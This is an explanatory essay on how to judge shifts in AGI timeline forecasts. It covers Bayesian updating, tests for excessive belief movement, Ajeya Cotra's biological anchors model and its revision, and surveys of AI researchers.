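# Judging AI timeline forecasts when expert opinion shifts

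## What an AGI forecast says and when new evidence should change it

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across nearly all cognitive work, although forecasters set different thresholds. Researchers, heads of AI companies and members of forecasting sites publish timelines, and other people use them to make plans in government and in their own careers.

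Forecasters brought their published AGI dates forward around the start of 2025, pushed them back in the second half of that year, and brought them forward again in 2026, reversing direction twice within about eighteen months. On Metaculus, a site that pools its members' forecasts, the date for strong AGI went from July 2031 to November 2033 within a year, as 80,000 Hours podcast host Wiblin (2026) reported in January in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*. By July, dates were moving earlier again, and Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, put his own date roughly a year earlier than before.

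Forecasts can swing like this for a good reason, when results come in that nobody could have counted on, but they can also swing because the mood around AI changed. The two look much alike from outside. Probability theory restricts how a consistent forecaster may revise an estimate, though it does not supply the right year. An outsider can check some of those restrictions without knowing much about AI.

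### Distributions, medians and definitions

A full timeline is a probability distribution over the year AGI arrives, including some probability that it never does. Forecasters usually report only the median date, by which they give AGI a 50% chance of having arrived.

A single year leaves out much of a forecast. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord uses the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of *AI 2027* and a leading figure among people who expect AGI soon. Kokotajlo's single most likely year for AI "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks" is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that it arrives by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some point after 2050, with a 10% chance on either side. His forecast gives a 28% chance of arrival in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the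 one after and 24% later. Someone who hears only "2030" will probably imagine a range of a year or so on either side. Ord remarks that most people treat a named year as the date when they can start complaining that AGI hasn't arrived.

Most of these distributions peak early and have a long right tail, because AGI cannot arrive before today but could arrive very late. Ord's own distribution, for what he calls transformative AI, has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 years to 100 years. In an August 2026 conversation with Wiblin, he kept the 2038 median and added that he could not rule out arrival within nine months. He thinks some public disagreements about timelines come from people describing different parts of the same curve. For example, if one person says that the world could change within a few years and another says that ten or twenty years is more likely, both are right on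 Ord's distribution.

Ord also argues that everyone should hold a broad distribution, because a narrow one implies that well-informed people who disagree with you have little chance of seeing things more clearly than you do. The argument has some force, but it treats each person's opinion as separate evidence when many of them have read the same few papers. A broad distribution still gives specific probabilities that others can hold the forecaster to. Ord, for example, puts about a one in five chance on transformative AI within five years.

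Definitions cause trouble of another kind. Forethought's essay reports the following medians, each for a milestone with its own wording.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | At least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 |
| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | Learns on the job as easily as a human, for any white-collar work | 2032 |
| Toby Ord | Could take over the world if misaligned, and doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress | 2038 |
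| Ege Erdil, co-founder of Epoch AI | Full automation of remote work | 2045 |

Kokotajlo's and Ord's dates in this table are eight years apart, but they are for different milestones. AI could match the best experts at cognitive work some years before it doubled the pace of science, which also depends on laboratories and factories, so one person could consistently hold both dates. Finding out whether two forecasters disagree requires asking both for the probability of the same milestone by the same date. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Erdil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra answered an identically worded question about when AI could replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their distributions overlapped a good deal. Since then, Kokotajlo's has shifted later and Erdil's earlier.

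Even a forecaster with a fixed definition of AGI may struggle to name the year in which AI met it. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside, which is easy to see from the valley but much harder to locate for hikers walking into the mist. A piece in *Nature* in February 2026 argued that existing AI already counts as AGI. Ord sets the bar somewhat higher but accepts that the point is debatable.

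### Two yardsticks of AI progress

Much of the argument over timelines refers to the time horizon, a measure from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the task length at which a model succeeds at a given rate, usually 50%. A horizon of four hours means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person four hours, not that the model can work for four hours. Wiblin says the horizon doubled every seven months up to the middle of 2024 and has doubled about every four months since, which multiplies it by eight in a year. By mid-2026 the best models had reached the top of METR's range. Wiblin cautions that the tasks are cleanly specified, that the people METR times are new to the code, and that a 50% success rate averages over uneven results. METR's rule of thumb is that a model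 always completes about a third of such tasks, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is broader and more abstract. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, combines each model's results on about 40 benchmarks (standard tests) into a single score, which lets people track the best available model over time without relying on any one test. Wiblin reads the index as showing a roughly constant rate of progress from 2022 to 2024 and a rate two to three times faster since September 2024, but acknowledges that other ways of analyzing the data show a smaller acceleration. No ECI score marks AGI, so anyone who uses the index or the time horizon to forecast a date has to assume what level would be enough.

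### How a result moves a forecast

Suppose a forecaster sorts the possible futures into three worlds. AGI arrives within five years in the fast world, in five to fifteen years in the medium world, and later than that in the slow world. She gives these worlds probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%. A company is about to announce whether its newest model can carry out a long research project unaided. Before the announcement, she writes down the probability of success in each world: 60% in the fast one, 40% in the medium one and 20% in the slow one.

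To apply Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, she multiplies each world's probability by the chance of the result in that world. If the model succeeds, the products are 0.18, 0.16 and 0.06, which add up to 0.40. She divides each product by that total so that the new probabilities sum to one, and gets 45%, 40% and 15%. If the model fails, she multiplies by 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 instead, divides by the new total, and gets 20%, 40% and 40%.

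| World | Before | Chance of success | After a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 30% | 0.6 | 45% | 20% |
| Medium | 40% | 0.4 | 40% | 40% |
| Slow | 30% | 0.2 | 15% | 40% |

The likelihood ratio determines how much an observation should shift the odds between two hypotheses. It is the probability of the observation if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. A success is three times as likely in the fast world as in the slow one (0.6 divided by 0.2), so the odds between them move from 1:1 to 3:1, giving probabilities of 45% for the fast world and 15% for the slow one.

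Before the announcement, she gave success a probability of 0.40 and failure 0.60. Weighted by those probabilities, her two possible future estimates for the fast world average 0.40 × 45% + 0.60 × 20% = 30%, which was her starting estimate. Her estimates for the slow world also average to their starting value of 30%, and her estimate for the medium world is the same after either outcome. Under this principle, called conservation of expected evidence, a forecaster's present probability must equal the average of the probabilities she expects to hold after the next observation. If she expected the announcement to raise her confidence in the fast world on average, she should already be more confident in it.

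Joe Carlsmith applied the rule to AI in 2023. When people try a new model such as GPT-4 and find it better than its predecessors, many who had not worried about AI risk begin to worry. Carlsmith grants that this makes sense for people who had not expected AI to improve so much so soon, or who met other unexpected evidence. People who did expect the improvement can consistently raise their forecasts after an impressive model only if they would have lowered them after a disappointing one. Suppose someone is 80% sure that the next model will impress him, and knows that an impressive model would raise his probability of AGI by some date from 30% to 35%. Then a disappointing model has to lower it to 10%, because 0.80 × 35% + 0.20 × 10% is 30%.

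A result can also be astonishing and carry no information about timelines. Suppose the forecaster would have given a certain feat a 5% chance in each of the fast, medium and slow worlds, and the feat happens. The products are 0.015, 0.020 and 0.015, which add up to 0.05. Dividing each by that total gives 30%, 40% and 30%, the probabilities she started with, because the 5% cancels out. Much AI news may be like this, impressive but about as likely whether AGI is five years away or twenty. Once she knows of a result, the tenth article about it is also about equally likely in every world, so it should not change her forecast.

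Wiblin says that how much the events of 2026 should change someone's timeline depends on what that person had been predicting. The time horizon's growth impressed him, but it continued on the trend he expected, so he lists it as not changing his own timeline in either direction.

That verdict holds for a forecaster who thought the trend equally likely to continue in every world. But many people have long timelines because they expect the trends to slow. Suppose the chance that the horizon stays on trend for another year is 0.9 in the fast world, 0.8 in the medium one and 0.6 in the slow one. A year on trend then raises the probability of the fast world from 30% to 35% and lowers that of the slow world from 30% to 23%. A break in the trend would cut the fast world to 13% and raise the slow world to 52%. The forecaster updates a little on the expected outcome and a lot on the unexpected one,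 as conservation of expected evidence requires. For someone who thought the trend might slow, a year of on-trend growth is therefore weak evidence for shorter timelines, and several such years in a row add up.

Small changes in probability can look large when converted into dates. Assume that within the medium world AGI is equally likely at any time between year five and year fifteen, and that the company's announcement does not change this. The forecaster's median starts ten years away. A success moves it to a little over six years away, and a failure moves it to twelve and a half. The success is three times as likely in the fast world as in the slow one, and it brings the median forward by nearly four years because a broad distribution is flat around its middle, where a small change in probability moves the median a long way. A two-year shift in someone's median may therefore reflect quite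 modest evidence, or a modest change of mood.

The likelihoods are the weak point of this method. The values 0.6 and 0.2 are judgements that competent people can disagree about, because nobody has observed many fast and slow worlds and counted how often each result occurred. A forecaster who picks the values after hearing the news can justify almost any change to her forecast. Writing them down beforehand doesn't make them correct, but it commits her to revising the forecast in the opposite direction if the result doesn't occur.

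### What waiting alone does

Each year that ends without AGI is also evidence, because it rules out the earliest part of the forecast's distribution. How much later this makes the median depends on how the forecaster thinks the chance of arrival changes from year to year.

If a forecaster gives AGI a constant 10% chance of arriving each year, the probability that it has still not arrived after *n* years is 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>. This falls to one half after about 6.6 years, which is her median forecast. If a year passes without AGI, the median is again 6.6 years away, so the median date has moved one year later even though her view of the technology has not changed.

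The median date moves less when the yearly chance of AGI rises over time. If a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance in the first year, 10% in the second, 15% in the third and so on, each assuming it hasn't already arrived, the median begins about four and a half years away. A first year without AGI pushes that date back by only about two months, because most of the probability lay in later years.

A falling yearly chance has the opposite effect. If the chance is 20% in the first year, 10% in the second and 5% in every year after that, one year without AGI moves the median more than four years later. Wiblin calls 2028 to 2032 a possible make-or-break window for AI, because by its end the industry will use so much of the world's chips, electricity and technical staff that it cannot keep growing at its present rate. For someone who accepts this and so expects the yearly chance to drop afterwards,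 each year without AGI towards the end of the window should move the median more than a year later.

Conservation of expected evidence requires the average of the possible future estimates, weighted by their probabilities, to equal the current estimate, but it allows a move in one direction to be more likely than a move in the other. Pruss (2023) discusses a puzzle that shows why. A cable installer is equally likely to come in the morning, from eight o'clock, or in the afternoon. There is bound to be some moment after eight when he has not yet come, and by then the customer has ruled out part of the morning and none of the afternoon, so her probability for the afternoon has risen. Suppose a morning arrival is equally likely at any time from eight to noon. By ten o'clock there is a 25% chance that he has come, which puts the probability of the afternoon at zero, and a 75% chance that he has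 not, which puts it at two thirds. The average is still one half. Similarly, the probability of AGI by the end of 2030 should drift down through most quiet months, balanced by a small chance of a sudden jump.

The first correction to any lengthening of timelines is to subtract the shift that comes from waiting alone. The Metaculus date moved 28 months later within about a year. If the yearly chance of AGI were constant, waiting would account for 12 of those months, and news or mood would account for the other 16. If the chance rises over time, waiting accounts for fewer months and the unexplained part grows. The split is rough because Metaculus members do not all assume the same curve, but reading all 28 months as a loss of faith in the technology overstates that loss.

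### How much movement is too much

Conservation of expected evidence also lets us examine a forecaster's record without knowing what she should have believed. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) start from the idea that a person who changes her mind for good reasons should, on average, become more certain. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in her probability, and uncertainty as p(1−p), where p is her current probability. Uncertainty peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5 and falls to zero when she is certain either way. They show that a rational forecaster's expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in her uncertainty.

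The proof takes one line of algebra. If her probability goes from p to q, the squared change minus the fall in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q).

The average of q must be p, so the right-hand side averages zero, whatever the evidence and however it arrives. We can check this with the forecaster who has three worlds. Her uncertainty about the fast world starts at 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21. It rises to 0.2475 after a success and falls to 0.16 after a failure. Weighted by their probabilities, 0.40 and 0.60, these average 0.195, an expected fall of 0.015. The squared change in her probability is 0.0225 after a success and 0.01 after a failure, which also averages 0.015 with the same weights.

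Suppose someone's probability of AGI by a fixed date runs 0.30, 0.50, 0.25, 0.45, reversing twice as the public mood did in 2025 and 2026. The squared changes are 0.04, 0.0625 and 0.04, for a total movement of 0.1425. After these three changes he is more uncertain than when he began, since his uncertainty has risen by 0.0375, from 0.21 to 0.2475. A forecaster who starts at 0.30 should expect a total movement of 0.21 by the time the question settles, and his movement so far is already about two thirds of that.

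A perfectly rational forecaster can move her probability of AGI by a given date from 0.30 to 0.50, then to 0.25, then to 0.45. These swings look bad but prove very little, because her next probability has to equal her current one only on average. For example, new evidence might move her from 0.30 to either 0.50 or 0.10, from 0.50 to either 0.25 or 0.75, and from 0.25 to either 0.45 or 0.05, with equal chances each time. Each pair averages to the number before it, so she breaks no rule, and she has a one in eight chance of following this path.

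Augenblick and Rabin's simplest bound requires movement of at least p(1−p)/0.05, where p is the starting probability, to reject rationality at the usual 5% level from one path that runs until the answer is known. For a start at 0.30, that is 4.2, about thirty times the movement in this path. A sharper version of their bound lowers this to about 2.5, which is still far more than the path contains.

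Pooling many forecasters works better. Augenblick and Rabin average the excess of movement over uncertainty reduction across many records and test whether the average differs from zero. They advise against running this test until total movement reaches about 3, which would take 22 paths like the one above. The records also need to be independent, but people who forecast AGI read the same announcements in the same week, so 22 forecasters who changed their forecasts together are closer to one observation than to 22.

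People do tend to revise their forecasts too much where the data allow the test. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than three thousand forecasters who gave probabilities on nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more movement than the reduction in uncertainty could justify. Those who moved a lot on one question tended to do so on others. Noise in the reported numbers would have to be implausibly large to explain the excess. Overreacting to new signals produces this pattern, and so does neglecting what one already knew. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found in an experiment and in betting and financial markets that people infer too much from weak signals and too little from strong ones. News about AI arrives mostly as weak signals, such as demonstrations and interviews, so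 there is some reason to expect AGI forecasts to move too much as well, though neither study examined them.

A reasonable forecast can change often. Kwa's *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* applies the same arithmetic to the probability that AI ends in catastrophe. Someone who starts at 50% and moves one percentage point at a time needs 2,500 steps on average to reach certainty (0.25 divided by 0.01 squared). If the evidence arrives evenly over ten years, that makes four or five steps a week. With five-point steps the average falls to 100, or ten a year, and with twenty-point steps it falls to about six over the whole decade. One reader who had been moving by five points every one to three weeks concluded that he was updating too much.

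Another participant, Lawrence, objected that the steps need not be even. If the catastrophe could strike in any week of the next ten years without warning, a rational forecaster would shift by less than a tenth of a point in a typical week and then perhaps make one large shift. The two agreed that how often to update depends on how the evidence arrives. Kwa thinks evidence about AI comes in many small pieces, but Lawrence was less sure that this describes most people's situation.

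The test also misses some errors. It can detect a tendency to drift back towards 50%, but it cannot detect any error in a step that starts at exactly 50%. A forecaster who ignores a piece of evidence altogether will pass, and so will one who reasons consistently from a mistaken picture of the world. Passing shows that a forecaster is coherent, but judging accuracy requires outcomes and a scoring rule.

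The test can't be applied to most published timelines, because it needs probabilities and they give only dates. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values can be highly likely for some rational person if nothing is known about the spread around each value. Medians are even less constrained, because today's median need not equal the average of tomorrow's possible medians. A run of dates such as 2031, 2033 and 2031 could therefore come from flawless reasoning or from mood alone. The test does work on forecasts that give the whole distribution, which Kokotajlo is one of the few forecasters to publish, because one can apply it to each range of years separately and add up the results.

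## The 2020 biological anchors forecast and its revision without new events

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety, built a model of AI timelines with a median of about 2050. Two years later she moved her median to about 2040 and attributed most of the change to thinking and conversation. Her revision shows that a forecast can move by about ten years with little news to prompt it. She also published her inputs, so others can use later data to find which were wrong.

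Cotra's milestone is transformative AI, which is more demanding than AGI. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an AXRP podcast interview, she defined it as software that makes the economy grow ten times faster, so that it doubles every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five.

### From brains to dates

The model compares the computation needed to train a transformative AI with the computation somebody could afford. It counts both in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train.

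Nobody knew how much computation it would take to train a transformative model, so Cotra took several estimates from biology, which she called anchors. One is the computation that all animal brains performed over the course of evolution, on the reasoning that a search of that size once produced human intelligence. Another is the computation one human brain performs while a person grows up. A third uses the size of the human genome to set the size of the model.

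The remaining anchors, which carry most of the weight, start from a neural network that does about as much computation per second as a human brain. Cotra then used scaling laws, which are measured relationships between a network's size and the data it needs, to estimate how many examples such a network would have to learn from. The training cost is

computation per second × seconds per example × number of examples.

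The middle term is the effective horizon length, meaning how long the model must act before it gets feedback on how well it did. A language model that predicts the next word has a horizon of about one second. A model that learns to run long projects might need examples that each last weeks or years, which would multiply the compute needed for training by millions. Cotra therefore used short, medium and long horizons as separate anchors.

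Ajeya Cotra spread 90% of her probability over the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low, as Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains. The result is one broad distribution over the FLOP required to train transformative AI with 2020 methods.

The model then uses three trends to convert FLOP into years. Companies become willing to spend more on a single training run. Hardware starts at 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per dollar, and that figure doubles about every two and a half years. Algorithms also improve, and Cotra assumed that this would halve the FLOP needed for the same result about every two and a half years, a gain of roughly 30% a year. For any given year, the model multiplies spending by FLOP per dollar to get the affordable FLOP, lowers the requirement to allow for better algorithms, and calculates how much of the distribution falls within the affordable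 amount. The result is the probability that someone could afford the training run by then, and building the system might take longer.

Cotra's best-guess inputs gave an 18% chance by 2036, 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100, according to a table in *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*. Her conservative inputs gave a median of 2090 and her aggressive ones 2040, so the median varied by fifty years across inputs she considered defensible. In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), the post that announced the model, Cotra warned that the numbers were still in flux because she had concentrated on the structure.

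### The revision of 2022

Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. Her earlier figure for 2036 was 15%, so her odds for that date had tripled. In the previous section's example, a successful demonstration of a long research project shifted the odds between the fast world and the slow one by the same factor, but Cotra made her revision without such a demonstration.

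The reason she ranked first was that AI would have to do less than she had assumed. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could perform nearly every task of a remote worker, including scientific research. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most of the work in AI research. If human researchers needed ten more years to build an AI scientist, and automation made that research ten times faster, the wait would be one year. One reader objected that researchers' labour may not be what limits AI research. Automating it would not make computers faster, and progress on two of the benchmarks that had surprised forecasters came from fairly simple methods and a lot of computation.

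Her next reason followed from the first. She had assumed that a transformative model would need to learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as people do, and that training this ability would take long examples. She had seen little evidence since 2020 that this training would take less compute than she had thought. But she was now less sure that the first transformative models would need the ability, because an AI that mainly writes code for AI research could work on tasks similar to those it had seen in training. She also gave explicit weight to simply scaling up language models to about the size of a brain. These models have a one-second horizon, compared with an average of 32 seconds in her old short-horizon anchor, so the training compute required in those scenarios falls by a factor of about 32.

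Cotra had treated spending and technical progress as fixed trends. In her revision, she allowed for profitable AI products to attract more research money and for AI to speed up some of the research. She also found a mistake in her starting estimate for hardware. Three corrections, by factors of 2.5, 2.5 and 1.5, raised her estimate of how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 nearly tenfold.

Some of her reasons for the revision were events since 2020. In her 2020 model, she had given an 80% chance that existing methods would work if developers scaled them up far enough. Progress could have stalled in the next two years, and when it didn't, she became modestly more confident that they would. Models had also improved on several benchmarks faster than forecasters had predicted. But she was surprised that companies had not found more valuable uses for language models, which she took as some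 evidence for a later date.

The new Chinchilla scaling law also pointed to a later date in Cotra's framework. Her 2020 rule implied that a network a thousand times larger needs about 250 times the data, while the new law implied that it needs a thousand times the data. Although the discovery made training more efficient, it pushed her date back because she held the size of the network fixed at that of a brain, and training a network of that size on more data takes more compute. A forecaster who held performance fixed instead would have taken the same result as a reason for an earlier date.

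Cotra attributed the revision mostly to thinking more and talking with people, and less to events in the world. Her list of reasons fits this, since the ones she ranked highest involve hardly any news.

### Whether thinking alone can justify a new date

The textbook form of Bayes' rule doesn't cover such a revision, because it assumes a forecaster who has already drawn every conclusion that follows from what she knows and who changes her forecast only when she observes something new. Real forecasters make mistakes and overlook consequences, and they should correct these when they notice them. Cotra's error about hardware prices is the clearest example. Anyone could have checked it in 2020, and the correction would have been right whatever her colleagues thought about AI.

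Conservation of expected evidence still applies when a forecaster revises a model without new events. Before Cotra re-examined her model, she should not have expected the corrections, on average, to raise or lower her probability of transformative AI by 2036. If most of them favour an earlier date, the original forecast may have been biased towards late dates, or the search for errors may have been more thorough in one direction. In the second case, every correction can be valid and the total still biased, because nobody looked for the errors that would have offset them.

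Cotra herself gave grounds for suspecting this in her case. By 2022 very short timelines had become much more common on LessWrong, the forum where she published, and in parts of the machine-learning community. Most of her social circle felt in their gut that AGI was near. For two years she had heard constant criticism that her dates were too late and very little that they were too early, although she thought most economists and AI researchers would have called them too early. She spent most of her time picturing worlds in which AI advanced quickly. She also noted a pressure to revise too little, since a large revision would make her earlier view look less reasonable.

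This makes her case hard to judge from outside. Good arguments for an earlier date would probably persuade both Cotra and the people around her, but a shift in mood would probably produce the same agreement, and she might give much the same reasons. Her agreement with her peers is therefore about equally likely under either explanation.

Cotra's individual reasons for the revision are more useful. The hardware correction is a fact about 2020 prices, and the claim about automating AI research can be tested by measuring how much AI speeds up that research. The lower bar for transformative AI needs more care, because part of the revision could come from changing the question. If transformative AI still means tenfold faster growth, automating AI research counts only to the extent that faster growth soon follows. If a forecaster counts the automation itself as the milestone without saying so,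 the date moves earlier because the target is easier to reach.

Cotra credited the researchers Carl Shulman, Paul Christiano, Daniel Kokotajlo and Tom Davidson with help on several of her main points. Davidson later published a version of her model extended to include AI's contribution to AI research, and its median was 2043. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, reported in a post collected on the archive page *Ajeya Cotra* that her move to 2040 came partly from reading Davidson's work. Anyone who treats 2040 and 2043 as independent estimates would therefore count some of the same argument twice.

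Readers also questioned whether the new numbers were consistent. Cotra's probability reached 10% by about 2026, rose by only 5 points over the next four years, and then rose by 20 points over the following six. One reader saw no reason for the slower rise in those four years and suggested moving the 10% date to 2027 or 2028. Others questioned why the yearly increase fell sharply after 2040, from nearly 4 points to 1. Cotra defended the general shape, arguing that spending on AI was rising quickly from a low base and could not do so for decades, so the yearly chance should be highest during the period of rapid growth. Her critics agreed that growth would slow but thought she could not know the slowdown would happen around 2040.

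### Moving before the event

Cotra's revision raises the question of whether she could have predicted it. Carlsmith's essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* describes people who can predict how their own views will change. Someone who accepts an abstract argument that advanced AI is dangerous may feel little fear while the systems are still hypothetical. They will worry more when they see a powerful system and the danger feels real, even though they expected such a system. Carlsmith advises people to ask how worried they will be at that point and to be that worried now. After applying this advice to himself, he gave less weight to his gut feeling, which was more sceptical about catastrophe than his reasoning was.

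Carlsmith's argument applies to AGI timelines if the forecast gives a probability of AGI by a fixed year. In 2020 Cotra gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036. To be consistent, she could have given at most a 43% chance that she would later raise this to 35%, because 43% of 35% already accounts for the full 15%. If she had thought that two more years of work would more likely than not bring her to 35%, she should have started higher. Her later rise to 35% is compatible with that limit, so the revision alone does not show that she ignored a foreseeable change.

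Medians are different, because a forecaster can expect hers to change a lot soon and still have no reason to change it today. For example, she might give AGI a 45% chance of arriving within five years and a 55% chance of taking more than twenty, which puts her median at over twenty years. She expects a test result that has an 80% chance of raising the 45% to 51% and a 20% chance of cutting it to 21%. These average to 45%, so her probability should stay where it is, but she can be 80% sure that her median will soon drop to five years or less.

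Timelines also differ from risk estimates in how fully a forecaster can allow for future evidence. Someone who thinks advanced AI will come eventually can prepare for the fear he will feel on encountering it, because he is almost certain to encounter it. But if an impressive model appears in 2022 and a forecaster had thought 2030 more likely, its early arrival gives her new information that she could not have fully allowed for in advance. To apply Carlsmith's test to a timeline, she has to estimate how likely the foreseen event is by a particular date.

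The test also assumes that the later opinion will be reasonable. If a man knows that he will feel like an excellent driver after four drinks, that gives him no reason to think he is one now. Suppose a forecaster expects that spending two years among people with short timelines will shorten her own. She should shorten them now if she expects good arguments to persuade her, but if she expects to yield to social pressure, she should keep her current forecast and plan to resist.

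### What later data showed

Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) draws on a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared Cotra's and Davidson's growth rates with Epoch AI's measurements and projections. Cotra's 2020 estimates were close on spending and the price of computation, so she more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. She did not account for training runs getting longer. Her largest error was on algorithmic progress, which she assumed would improve by about 30% a year. Epoch's figure is about 200%, a tripling each year.

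Cotra had relied on one study, by Hernandez and Brown, of programs that recognise images. Between 2012 and 2019, the computation needed to match an early program called AlexNet fell by a factor of 44, halving about every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate for a transformative model, because researchers could not optimise for it directly as they can for a narrow benchmark. Later research found that the measured rate varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Matching AlexNet was an easy task, and most of the gains on it had already been made. Cotra had written that she spent less time on this input than on any other, and a reader of her 2022 post pointed to newer data suggesting that the computation needed was halving every year.

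Rough arithmetic shows how much this matters. Alexander puts the model's distance from GPT-3 to AGI at about twelve orders of magnitude, or a factor of a trillion. Cotra's growth rates multiply to a factor of about 2.4 a year. Alexander's text gives 3.6, but that is Epoch's figure for physical computation alone. If growth stays constant, dividing the logarithm of the distance by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor gives the number of years to AGI, and so a date.

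| Inputs | Growth per year | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's, 2020 | 2.4× | 32 | 2052 |
| The same, with the AlexNet rate left as measured | 3.1× | 24 | 2044 |
| The same, with Epoch's algorithmic progress | 5.5× | 16 | 2036 |
| All of Epoch's rates | 10.7× | 12 | 2032 |

The first row nearly reproduces Cotra's published median, so the shortcut isn't badly off. Slowing the AlexNet rate delayed her forecast by about eight years, nearly as much as the whole 2022 revision changed it. By the same arithmetic, the hardware mistake she did correct shifted the forecast by about two and a half years. Alexander says that fixing algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close to current estimates. The table suggests that this fix closes most of the gap and that faster growth in physical computation accounts for the last few years. Crox's recalculation gives 2030,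 but he used Davidson's version of the model, in which AI speeds up the research.

The corrected input is uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates that put the halving time at six to eight months. Combined with Epoch's figure for growth in physical computation, these give dates from 2030 to 2032. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), puts the halving time at two months. At that rate, the twelve orders of magnitude would have taken about five years, and AGI would have arrived in 2025. But this estimate covers how fast developers learn to match abilities that some model already has, which is probably easier than reaching new ones, so even if it is sound, it may be the wrong number for Cotra's model.

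Her structure has held up better than her inputs, though it had serious critics. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, argued in 2021 that the whole method was unsound. He thought brains and training runs use computation so differently that the amount one uses is no guide to the amount the other needs. He also expected researchers to find a new approach that a steady rate of algorithmic progress could not represent, much as flight went from impossible in 1900 to ordinary by 1920. If existing methods would take until the 2050s, he reasoned, people would look for better ones and probably find them sooner.

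Alexander replies that no such break had occurred by 2026 and that gains from scale had stayed mostly predictable. He counts one bend in the trend since Cotra's forecast, around 2024, when developers began to let models compute for longer before answering, and he thinks it is too small to matter over twelve orders of magnitude. This may be too generous to Cotra's model, which counts only the computation used in training and so omits the computation used to produce answers. Alexander does credit Yudkowsky's broader reasoning that either existing methods would succeed early or new ones would replace them, and that AGI would arrive before 2050 in both cases. But that reasoning doesn't predict a particular year, and it will be right only if AGI does arrive by then.

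The strange anchors had less effect on the forecast than the argument over them suggested. The highest and lowest roughly cancel, and according to Alexander the results hardly change if one keeps only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days. David Roodman reviewed a draft in April 2020, and *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* mainly criticises the draft's ecumenical approach. Averaging the anchors' distributions makes sense if one anchor is right and nobody knows which, but if they are all noisy measurements of the same quantity, the usual method gives more weight to the more precise ones and produces a narrower result.

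A more damaging flaw was that Cotra entered the growth rates as single numbers. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out that this made the model overconfident, and he guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than she had assumed. The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist had noticed that an elaborate model could depend on one or two rough guesses, but he was most concerned about whether hardware would keep getting cheaper and mentioned algorithmic progress only briefly. If Cotra had used a range for algorithmic progress that included a factor of three a year, the model would have put much more probability on the 2030s.

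It is too early to grade the headline date. Alexander calls the 2050s implausible and says 2030 "matches the current vibes", but he is comparing both dates with what people believe in 2026. Economic growth has not sped up tenfold, so Cotra's median could still prove too early, and the corrected date of about 2030 could prove much too early. In 2020 her model gave transformative AI roughly a 10% chance of arriving by 2031. If it arrives by then, the forecast will score poorly, although events with a 10% chance should happen about one time in ten.

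## Surveys of AI researchers whose median date moved by years

Cotra revised her own forecast and gave her reasons. A survey of researchers produces one median date for a large group, mostly without reasons, and the next survey has partly different respondents. If the median moves by several years between surveys, it may be because researchers changed their minds or because different researchers answered.

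The longest series of such surveys began in 2016 under the researcher Katja Grace. Its largest round was AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. Her team emailed everyone it could reach who had published in 2022 at any of six leading AI venues (five conferences and one journal), a total of 18,459 working addresses. Between 11 and 24 October 2023, 2,778 people answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%.

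The main question is about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are told to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, and to assume that science continues without major disruption. This milestone is more demanding than AGI because it includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people.

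AI Impacts calculates the published date from respondents' estimates. Half the respondents give the number of years until the chance of this milestone reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half give the chance that it arrives within 10, 20 and 40 years. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averages the curves year by year, and reports the year in which the average reaches 50%. In the 2023 survey, that year was 2047.

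AI Impacts published the latest round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026. The team sent 19,874 invitations in December 2024 to people who had published at the same six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The Hungarian financial news site Portfolio gives the main results in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

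| Survey taken | Respondents | Response rate | 50% date, all tasks | 50% date, all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 738 | about 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

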